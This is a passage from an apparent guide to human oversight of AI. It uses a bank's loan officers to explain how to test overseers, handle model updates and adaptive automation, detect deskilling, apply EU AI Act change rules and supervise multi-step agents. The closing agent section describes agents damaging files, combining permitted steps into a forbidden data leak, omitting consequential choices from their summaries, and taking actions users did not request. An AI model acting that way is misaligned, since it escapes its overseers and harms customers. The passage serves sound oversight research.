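The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0.25 for 0.60 and −1.28 for 0.10, so her sensitivity, $d'$, is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5, and $c$ is about 0.5. A sensitivity of zero would mean she could not tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive $c$ means she leans towards accepting.

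Invented results for three other officers show why the bank needs both numbers.

| Officer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer above | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More suspicious | 78% | 22% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| More perceptive | 78% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Rejects files at random | 60% | 60% | 0.0 | −0.3 |

If a test counted only hits, the random officer would score as high as the first one, and the suspicious officer as high as the perceptive one. Such a test would also encourage the wrong training, since a lecture on the dangers of AI could raise the hit rate just by making everyone reject more. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that because automation bias is the only bias Article 14 mentions, providers may have an incentive to design systems that push overseers to overcorrect. A test for automation bias, which the draft standard prEN 18229-3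 also covers, should therefore count false alarms as well as hits.

False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. If each rejection reverses the software's decision, the first officer corrects 120 wrong decisions but overturns 380 correct ones, leaving the bank with 460 wrong decisions instead of the 200 it would have had without her. If a rejection only sends the file to a colleague for a fuller check, most of the 380 false alarms take up time but do no lasting harm.

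Whether her threshold is right depends on what each kind of mistake costs. To keep the total cost as low as possible, she should reject an output when

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{evidence} \mid \text{correct})} > \frac{\Pr(\text{correct})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

With 95 correct outputs for every 5 wrong ones, the first fraction on the right is 19. If both mistakes are equally bad, she should reject an output only when the evidence in the file is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. At her sensitivity, she would then catch about 25 errors and raise about 14 false alarms, a net gain of 11 correct decisions in 4,000. Her actual threshold makes sense if a miss is nearly nine times as bad as a false alarm. A bank that can't justify a ratio like that should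 improve the evidence in the file before asking her to be more vigilant.

### How many errors a test needs

Another 200 errors would probably give a slightly different hit rate. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion $p$ measured on $n$ errors is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 120 hits out of 200, her hit rate is 60 per cent, plus or minus about 7 percentage points, so her long-run rate plausibly lies between 53 and 67 per cent. With 18 hits out of 30, the rate is again 60 per cent but the margin is about 17.5 points, so the bank could not tell whether she misses fewer than a quarter of errors or more than half.

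The pass mark should take this margin into account. If the bank wants good evidence that an officer catches at least 60 per cent of errors, the lower end of the interval has to be at least 60 per cent. By the same formula, she would have to catch 134 errors in a test containing 200, or 23 in a test containing 30.

Severe failures are the hardest to test because there are few realistic examples. Suppose the bank inserts 30 errors that would each lead to a family losing its home, and the officer catches all 30. She could still miss almost one in ten such errors in the long run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that she misses fewer than 1 per cent, the bank would need about 300 such errors and no misses. If these errors arise once in 10,000 files, a test at the natural rate would take three million files. The bank can insert them more often in a separate exercise, but this measures whether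 officers recognise a severe error when they are expecting one. The bank should also have a technical safeguard for such failures that doesn't depend on anyone noticing them.

Even the 4,000-file test would take 400 hours at six minutes per file, or nearly 17 working days if the bank's four officers shared the work. Sharing the files would also make the result an average, which can hide large differences between officers. For example, the four might catch 80, 70, 50 and 40 per cent of the errors in their files, which averages 60. Each officer would see only 50 errors, so an individual rate near 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With so few officers, the average is also a poor guide to how well the next person the bank hires would do.

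In a very small sample, an officer may also catch every error, and a hit rate of 1 makes $d'$ infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and divides by one more than the number of errors, so an officer who catches ten errors out of ten has a corrected rate of 10.5/11, or about 95 per cent.

### How a test can mislead

The simplest way to shorten the test is to put errors in a larger share of the files. If half the files contain errors, a test with 200 errors needs only 400 files and 40 hours of work. But officers who find a mistake in every second file will look harder than they would in their normal work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concludes that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, because reviewers spend their effort on outputs that are nearly always right. In *Counting the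 Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that was told the true error rate checked more as that rate rose. People may react differently, so the bank could run part of the test at the realistic error rate and see whether the hit rate drops.

Tests that use only obvious errors make overseers look better than they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted errors of varying severity into scientific papers and found that almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Omissions may be even harder to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that every AI system missed all involved deleted information. Although these studies tested AI reviewers rather than people, the bank should still test its officers on both obvious errors and omissions, such as a misread income, which is easy to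 check against the payslip, and a missing letter about a hospital stay, which leaves nothing on the screen to check.

Officers who know that a test is under way may also be more alert than usual. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93 per cent of participants who had been told about AI errors later said they had noticed some, against 81.6 per cent of the others. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how many errors participants caught, but they suggest that a briefing changes how people look at the output. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. A bank could tell its officers that such exercises happen without telling them when, and use copies of old files so that a missed error can't harm a customer.

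A test also requires a known right answer, and Langer and colleagues point out that sometimes there isn't one. Inserting errors solves part of this problem. If the bank changes an income from 2,900 euros to 1,900, it knows that the figure is wrong. But the remaining 3,800 outputs are only presumed correct, and some of the officer's 380 false alarms may be real errors that nobody had noticed. Experts who don't know the software's recommendation should recheck a sample of these alarms before the bank counts them against her. When people disagree about what fairness requires, a recheck can't settle whether a refusal was fair, so the bank has to choose a definition before the test and report it with the result.

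*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but an officer reviewing individual files can't detect unfairness that appears only across many of them. Suppose the software refuses 20 per cent of men and 26 per cent of equally creditworthy women. An officer who reads 30 files from each group in a day sees about six refusals of men and eight of women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 1,000 files from each group, there would be about 200 refusals of men and 260 of women, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Gaudeul and colleagues likewise detected the influence of their discriminatory AI by pooling the choices of many professionals.

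Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of monitoring to a separate layer of oversight that works with aggregate data over days or weeks. The bank should therefore test whoever is responsible for that layer as well as the loan officers. It could insert the disparity into a copy of one month's records and see whether and how quickly that person finds it. It could also check whether they report a disparity in a month when the groups were treated alike.

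## Keeping control when the system adapts

A bank that tests its loan officers and lending software together learns how well they work together at the time of the test. That result can become out of date if the supplier updates the software, if the bank starts letting the software decide small loans by itself on busy afternoons, or if the officers have stopped opening payslips after a year.

The model, the division of work and the overseer can all change, and each kind of change needs its own safeguards. The item on "dynamic self-adaptation" in China's guidelines could cover changes to the model and the division of work, but not changes in the overseer's trust, habits and skill.

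### When the model changes

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how an update affects what people have learned about an AI system's mistakes. A new model can be more accurate and still make the person and the AI perform worse together, because it makes some of its mistakes in cases where the person has learned to trust the system.

Their measure of this is compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one keeps:

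$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version got right}}$$

Suppose the old lending software is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. The officer knows which 100 it gets wrong, say those of self-employed applicants with irregular income, and decides them correctly herself. She accepts the other 900 recommendations. The new version is right on 930 cases, but it is wrong on 60 of the 900 cases where she trusts it.

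| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the software gets right | 900 | 930 |
| Errors among the 100 cases she checks | 100 | 10 |
| Errors among the 900 cases she trusts | 0 | 60 |
| Errors that reach customers | 0 | 60 |

The new version keeps 840 of the 900 correct answers, so its compatibility is about 93 per cent. The software's accuracy has risen from 90 to 93 per cent, while the accuracy of the officer and software together has fallen from 100 to 94 per cent.

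No real officer catches every error in the weak cases. If she catches a share $d$ of them, $100(1-d)$ errors reach customers with the old version and $60 + 10(1-d)$ with the new one. The update lets more errors through whenever $d$ is more than one third, and the increase grows with $d$, so an incompatible update does more harm when the overseer knows the old system well. An officer who catches 70 per cent would let through 30 errors before the update and 63 after it, while one who catches none would let through 100 before and 70 after.

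The loss lasts until she learns the new weak cases. If she found all 70, she would have fewer files to check than before. But she learns only if someone shows her the errors, and many lending errors take months to appear or never do.

#### Training for compatibility

On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that current machine learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. Ordinary training has no reason to do so, because it reduces the total error without regard to which cases the old model got right. They propose retraining with an extra penalty for new errors. In simplified form, the developer minimises

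$$\text{all errors} + \lambda \times \text{new errors}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much compatibility matters. Suppose the supplier has a second candidate, which is right on only 915 cases but newly wrong on just 5. The first candidate scores $70 + 60\lambda$ and the second $85 + 5\lambda$, so the supplier should choose the second if $\lambda$ is above about 0.27. With an officer who handles the weak cases perfectly, 5 errors would then reach customers instead of 60.

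With a high $\lambda$, the software keeps more of its old faults, so the officer has to go on checking for them. If the bank can teach its officers in a week where the more accurate version makes new mistakes, that version may be the better choice.

Compatibility also counts every correct answer of the old model, whether or not anyone relied on it. An officer who always checked seasonal workers' files herself loses nothing when the software gets worse at assessing them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. One method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 71.9 per cent for one user but worsened it by 20.7 per cent for another. Personalised versions would also be hard to defend in lending if identical applicants got different recommendations because different officers handled their files.

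#### Many small updates

Software that learns during use may change too gradually for any single update to alarm anyone. Suppose it changes once a month and each version keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's correct answers. If the losses fall on different cases each time and later versions correct none of them, after a year the software keeps only $0.99^{12}$, or about 89 per cent, of the original correct answers. It would get about 100 of the 900 trusted cases wrong, although each monthly comparison showed only a 1 per cent loss. The bank should therefore compare each new version with both last month's version and the one its officers learned on.

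### When the division of work changes

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between a person and a machine during operation. It can take work from an overloaded person or give work back to someone whose attention has drifted.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested the second use in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants steered, managed fuel and watched an automated system that monitored the engines. One group took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the rest, the task stayed automated throughout.

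All groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. After the ten minutes of manual work, both adaptive groups noticed significantly more failures than before. A bank could try something similar by having officers decide a batch of routine files without the system's help halfway through a shift. But the simulation lasted 90 minutes, so it can't show how often people would need a period of manual work over several months.

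In an experiment reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), participants controlled a changing process while monitoring a second task. Automation took over part of the control for 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the time, at a low, intermediate or high level.

No combination was best on every measure. Low-level automation produced the best performance on the main task. Intermediate levels gave people a better understanding of the situation, but this didn't improve their performance or lighten their workload. When the main task was automated for longer, people felt their workload was lighter and did better on the second task. A designer therefore has to decide which of these outcomes matters most before choosing a schedule.

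#### What people lose as automation increases

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) draws on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the degree of automation correlated with performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance was better with more automation while the automation worked (a correlation of 0.51), but worse after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

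The pattern was stronger, with correlations of 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that people should keep some role in choosing actions if they may have to take over. The −0.90 may be unreliable because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a failure. Also, most participants in the 18 experiments were students.

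For the bank, the boundary is between software that shows "debt ratio 48 per cent, two missed payments" and software that shows "reject". If the bank wants officers to still be able to decide on their own during an outage, it could have the software show only the analysis for some files.

Johnson's meta-analysis covers 35 studies, published between 2000 and 2025, that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Adaptive automation reduced workload by about 0.5 standard deviations and improved task performance by about 0.35. It also improved failure handling and situation awareness by about 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.55. These figures are approximate, and Johnson describes some of the evidence too favourably. For example, Johnson says intermediate automation improved performance in Kaber and Endsley's experiment, but they did not find this.

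#### Who starts the shift

In adaptive automation, the system decides when to shift a task between itself and the operator. In adaptable automation, as Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) define it in *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?*, the operator decides when and how much to delegate. This keeps authority with the person, but an officer with 90 alerts on her screen may be too busy to notice that she should delegate some of them.

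If the system decides, the trigger can be the person's state (such as measured fatigue), an event (such as an alarm), or a drop in performance. In Johnson's comparison, triggers based on the person's state brought the largest gains, and those based on performance brought the smallest and least consistent. Some operators worried that the machine would take over whenever they faltered, and in some experiments performance triggers increased fatigue and anxiety.

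A performance trigger worked well for Parasuraman and colleagues, though. The results may differ because their system responded to poor monitoring by giving the person more to do, not less. A machine that takes a task away after a mistake also takes away the person's chance to correct the mistake. This is another reason for caution about the power-grid design by Fan and colleagues, in which the machine can take over from a tired operator.

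Johnson suggests a compromise in which the system offers to step in and the person accepts or declines. At the bank, the screen might read "Queue above 100. Let the software decide loans under 2,000 euros until five o'clock?" The officer still decides whether to hand over those loans, but she doesn't have to watch the queue. For emergencies that leave no time to ask, the bank would need to approve the handover in advance.

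#### Knowing who is in charge

Suppose the software starts deciding small loans by itself at two o'clock, and the only sign is a grey icon in the corner of the screen. The loan officer still believes that every file comes to her. At three, a faulty data feed makes the software refuse everyone who banks with a particular competitor. Her stop button still works, but she sees no reason to press it, because the software handles these cases without her and no odd refusals appear in her queue.

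Researchers call this mode confusion. According to some studies in Johnson's review, people may fail to take over because they expect the automation to deal with the problem. In another study, users came to distrust a system that changed modes too often or for no clear reason. Trust was better calibrated when the system showed who was in control or why control had shifted.

The bank's display should therefore show which kinds of case the software is deciding now, since when and why, and the officer should have to confirm any change that gives her new responsibilities. The bank can test the display by interrupting officers at random moments and asking who is deciding the small loans. It should also limit how often the division of work can change. If automation starts and stops at the same threshold of 100 files, a queue hovering around that number could switch it on and off every few minutes.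 Starting automation at 100 files and stopping it only when the queue falls below 60 would prevent this.

### When the person changes

Even when the model and the division of work stay fixed, the overseer changes. She may come to trust the software too much, lose practice at judging cases without it, or take on its biases.

#### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

The most direct evidence so far comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The system marked suspected growths on the screen and switched on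 automatically on some days and off on others.

The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

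A loss of skill or attention is one possible explanation for the fall, but doctors didn't work under controlled conditions, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change.

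The rate with AI switched on, 25.3 per cent, was also lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the only problem had been the loss of the AI's help on days without it, the rate with AI should not have fallen. Either the doctors' attention had declined on all days, or the patients or working conditions had changed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

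A newer trial did not find a lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
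|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. The trial found neither a loss of skill afterwards nor a lasting improvement. It could have missed a modest change, because the results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of detection to a 12 per cent rise. The results for inexperienced doctors are also uncertain, because three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase and the group had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice.

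The two studies may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using AI. If so, the bank would be most at risk on a day when the software is down and officers who normally use it have to decide alone.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". But doctors may have improved over the three years for reasons unrelated to the software, which could hide a loss of skill. Together, these studies make deskilling a plausible risk that an organisation should measure, but they don't establish how large it is.

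#### How people pick up a machine's bias

An officer's judgement can also shift while her skills stay intact. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to an AI system and back to other people.

1. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
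2. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. New participants judged faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. At the start, their first answers were "more sad" about 51 per cent of the time. By the last block of trials, this had risen to 61 per cent.

The third step measures each participant's answer before they see the AI's, so participants had learned to see more sadness rather than simply copied the answer on the screen. No such drift occurred when the answers came from other people instead of the classifier.

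The classifier exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If the labels were random except that 53 per cent of them were "sad", no feature of the faces would predict them, and the best strategy would be to answer "sad" every time. A classifier trained on such labels did that. When the researchers used accurate labels and switched 3 per cent of them to "sad", the classifier's bias stayed at 3 per cent.

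Lending software trained on officers' past decisions could go wrong in the same way. If officers disagree about borderline applicants but refuse slightly more than half, the software may learn to refuse nearly all of them. Officers who work with it may then become stricter, and their decisions would be used to train the next version. Training on repayment records instead would weaken this loop but not remove it, because the bank never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid.

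People can also learn from an accurate algorithm. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving to the right. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. With an algorithm that overestimated, their estimates shifted upwards. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the biased one had influenced them just as much. Asking officers whether the software has affected their judgement would therefore be a poor way to measure its influence.

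In both experiments, people judged before seeing the AI's answer. Having officers judge first may keep them from copying the current recommendation, but it doesn't protect them from gradually adopting the software's tendencies. The tasks were short and relied on quick impressions, so loan officers who examine documents for several minutes may be less susceptible. But in the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a discriminatory AI shifted professionals' choices even though they often disagreed with it, which gives some reason to expect an effect on loan officers too.

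#### How little research follows overseers over time

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that followed overseers while their AI system changed. The colonoscopy studies come closest, but they followed people working with one AI product and were not designed to measure the effect of updates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviewed AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. None of the 35 experiments on adaptive automation in Johnson's review measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two tested manual performance afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline.

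An organisation therefore can't look up how many updates a year its overseers can absorb or how much practice they need. It has to set cautious limits and collect its own data.

### Procedures for controlled change

#### Frozen versions and limits on change

The simplest protection is to decide cases with a frozen version of the software, which does not change until someone at the bank releases the next one. A separate copy can keep learning, as in Fan and colleagues' grid design. If the supplier hosts the software, the contract should name the version and require notice before it changes. Otherwise, the supplier may replace the model without the bank noticing.

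A frozen model can become less accurate as conditions change. After a large local employer closes, for example, an old model may overestimate hundreds of applicants' future incomes. Some systems, such as those that detect new kinds of fraud, may have to adapt within hours. For these, the bank can set limits on changes in advance and have a separate program stop any change that exceeds them. A buyer should also consult TS 8200's requirements for continuously learning systems.

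The limits should cover what officers rely on as well as overall accuracy. The values below are invented.

| What the bank measures | Limit for release without further approval |
|---|---|
| Total errors on 1,000 reference files | No more than the current version |
| New errors, compared with the version officers learned on | At most 10 |
| Change in the refusal rate for any group of applicants | At most 2 percentage points |
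| Files passed to officers each day | Between 200 and 240 |

The update in the earlier example would pass a check on total errors, because it makes 70 instead of 100, but fail a check on new errors, because 60 of those 70 are new. The bank could still release it, but someone would first have to decide how to prepare the officers.

#### Retesting and notice

The bank looks for new errors by running both versions on the same reference files, for which it knows the right answers. This takes no officer time, so it can happen before every release. The supplier must not train on these files, because good results on them would then prove little. If the new version exceeds a limit, or if the screen or the division of work has changed, the bank should repeat the test with officers, using the method from the previous section. This test should include files on which the new version does worse than the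 old one.

A notice that "accuracy has risen to 93 per cent" could encourage officers to trust the 60 new errors. They need to know which kinds of cases the system now tends to get wrong: "The new version is more reliable for self-employed applicants. It often underestimates people who changed jobs in the past six months, so check the new contract." A few real examples would help officers recognise such files.

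The bank should also look for errors that the reference files didn't reveal. Suppose its four officers read 240 files a day, including 40 chosen at random from those they would otherwise leave to the software. If one in 15 of the random files is wrong because of the update, the officers will see two or three such errors a day. They would see six or seven if they read 100 random files. For the first weeks after an update, it therefore makes sense to move some of their time from the usual low-confidence cases to random ones.

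A gradual release limits the damage further. If the new version handles only a tenth of the bank's 1,200 daily applications, about 7 people a day are exposed to its new errors instead of 72. One officer should handle all the files from the new version, so nobody has to remember two sets of weaknesses.

#### Rollback

If an update goes wrong, the bank needs to be able to restore the previous version quickly. It has to keep that version in working order, with its settings and data formats, and rehearse the switch. Restoring the old version doesn't reverse refusals the faulty one has already issued, so the bank should also record the version number with each decision. Staff can then find and reopen the affected applications.

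Officers have to adjust to a rollback just as they do to an update. Suppose they have worked with the new version for six months and now check only its 70 weak cases. If the bank restores the old version overnight, 90 of the old version's 100 errors will fall on cases the officers no longer check. The bank should give notice of rollbacks too, and if the new version has been in use for a long time, it may be safer to repair it or pause automatic decisions.

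Rolling back the software also does not undo any change in the officers' own judgement. If the software had been too strict with younger applicants, the bank should check whether officers have become stricter with them as well.

#### Practice without the machine

Officers can keep up their skills by deciding some files without seeing the software's output. If each officer does 12 such files a week at six minutes each, this takes 72 minutes, or 4 per cent of a 30-hour reviewing week. The bank should include old cases with known errors among these files, give officers feedback, and track the results over time.

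Practice alone may not be enough. The Polish doctors performed 47 per cent of their examinations without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If the fall reflected lost attention, regular manual work didn't prevent it. The bank should therefore measure how well officers do on their practice files and collect enough results to detect a decline. Reliably detecting a fall like the Polish one would take roughly 800 examinations in each period, so a few weeks of one officer's practice files could show only a very large decline. Pooling all the officers' results would help.

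The bank should also record officers' independent judgements on the same kinds of file every few months. If their refusals drift toward the software's known bias, the officers may need retraining even if their overall accuracy hasn't changed.

### What the AI Act requires when a system changes

The EU's AI Act regulates changes to high-risk systems mainly through the concept of a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after the system has gone on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

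A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if the system stays with the same deployer. For lending software, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Human oversight is among the requirements assessed, so an unplanned update that removed the officers' ability to reverse a refusal would probably be a substantial modification, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen would not.

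If a system continues to learn after the initial assessment, the Act does not treat changes to the system and its performance as a substantial modification, provided that the provider determined them in advance, at that assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also inform the deployer of these changes in the instructions for use. A provider could, for example, document that the software will adjust its estimates of income every month within stated limits. The statement "the system improves through use" would probably be too vague to determine the changes in advance.

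Article 15 also requires developers of these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and to address any such loops with suitable measures. This rule covers officers' decisions that become training data after the software has influenced them. It is less clear whether it covers a lasting change in an officer's judgement when her decisions are never fed back into the software.

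If the bank substantially modifies high-risk software and the software remains high-risk, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. A bank that retrains purchased software on its own loans should first find out whether the supplier's assessment covered such retraining. The answer also affects whether a system already on the market keeps its exemption, which ends when the system's design changes significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

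These rules concern changes to the system, so an update can comply with them and still leave officers with an outdated idea of where the software fails. If the provider planned for accuracy to rise from 90 to 93 per cent and documented how, the 60 new errors in trusted cases might not trigger a new assessment. The bank would still have to give its overseers the training and support that Article 26 requires once it applies. To do that in time, the bank should get the supplier to agree to list new errors with every update.

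## Supervising agents that act in many steps

Lending software gives a loan officer one recommendation per application, so she knows what she is approving. An AI agent instead receives a goal, plans how to reach it, and takes many actions using tools such as a database or an email account. The agent can act differently from one task to the next even when nobody has updated it, which makes its weak points harder to learn than those of a fixed scoring model.

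Suppose the bank's software misread some scanned payslips last week, and the bank refused 40 of the affected applicants. An officer tells an agent to correct this. The agent takes 10 actions to find the applications. For each one, it opens the file, reads the payslip, corrects the income, reruns the score, drafts a letter with the new decision and sends it. In total it takes 10 + 40 × 6 = 250 actions.

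### Why approving each action is not enough

At 20 seconds each, 250 approvals would take the officer 83 minutes. Many people avoid this work by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information because it showed a command but not its effect. Someone who approves "python3 setup.py", for instance, authorises whatever code that file contains.

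A sequence of individually harmless steps can also cause harm. The bank may let an agent open customer files, copy figures into a spreadsheet and share spreadsheets with the firm that prints its letters. An officer who approves these steps one at a time may not notice that together they send customers' incomes outside the bank. The title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this problem.

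After the task, the officer often relies on the agent's own summary. A summary such as "Corrected 40 incomes and sent 40 letters" can be true but omit that six payslips were illegible and the agent used last year's figures instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a separate AI monitor can find consequential choices that an agent did not report, and locate the evidence for them. A link to the six payslips would help the officer more than a second summary, because she could check them herself.

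### One task under five schemes

The officer could supervise the payslip task in five ways.

| Scheme | Approvals | What she could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 250 | The one bad action among the routine ones |
| Approve only irreversible or costly actions | 40, one for each letter | A mistake in an earlier step, such as a misread payslip |
| Approve the plan | 1 | Anything the agent does badly or differently when it carries out the plan |
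| Set permissions beforehand | 0 if the rules allow letters, 40 if they say "ask" | A case that the rules didn't foresee |
| Watch and interrupt | 0 | Harm that happens faster than she can react |

**Approving only irreversible or costly actions** usually removes most of the prompts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, estimated in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the payslip task the share is 16 per cent. If the officer takes two minutes to compare each letter with its payslip, she spends 80 minutes, about as long as 250 quick approvals would take, but none of that time goes to requests to open files.

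*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends explicitly specifying the oversight for financial transfers, deletions, credentials, permission changes and external messages. People won't always agree on which other actions need approval. When reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Escalating every doubtful action is also risky, because needless prompts use up attention that reviewers will need for dangerous actions later.

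People seem more willing to exercise judgement when **approving the plan** than when approving single actions. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). From the plan, the officer could see that the agent will search only last week's applications, although the fault began a week earlier, but not that it will misread the seventeenth payslip. A checkpoint after the first five letters would help her catch that kind of error. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end.

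How well **watching and interrupting** works depends on the agent's speed and the order in which it does the work. An agent that takes an action every three seconds finishes the task in twelve and a half minutes. If the officer needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the agent, it has time for ten more actions. Those actions would send one or two more letters if the agent completes each application before starting the next, or ten if it saves all the letters for the end. Holding the letters in a queue would give her time to react, as with the delayed execution discussed for handovers.

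The schemes also combine well. The officer could approve the plan, let the agent carry out the reversible steps by itself, and release the 40 letters together after reading them, which takes two approvals. She could also release the letters unread with the same two approvals, so the number of approvals is a poor measure of how much she supervised.

#### Permissions in advance

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that written rules meant to avoid constant prompts gave weaker protection than approving every action. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

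One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI check passed on to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Scheme | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
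|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI check first | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules set beforehand | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. When asked about an action they hadn't requested, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases. Fewer prompts did not make them more careful. The experiment can't show why, because the three designs differed in several ways and Yan recruited part of the third group later without random assignment. Some approvals were also reasonable, since a user may want travel insurance that she didn't request.

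Only "allow" and "never" rules settle a decision in advance. In the earlier example, "Never send customer data outside the bank" would have blocked the shared spreadsheet, while "Ask before sharing a file" would have left the decision to an officer who might have been answering her fiftieth prompt of the day.

### Do experienced users supervise less or differently?

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, is the largest source on how people supervise agents in practice. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes,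 asks a question or is interrupted.

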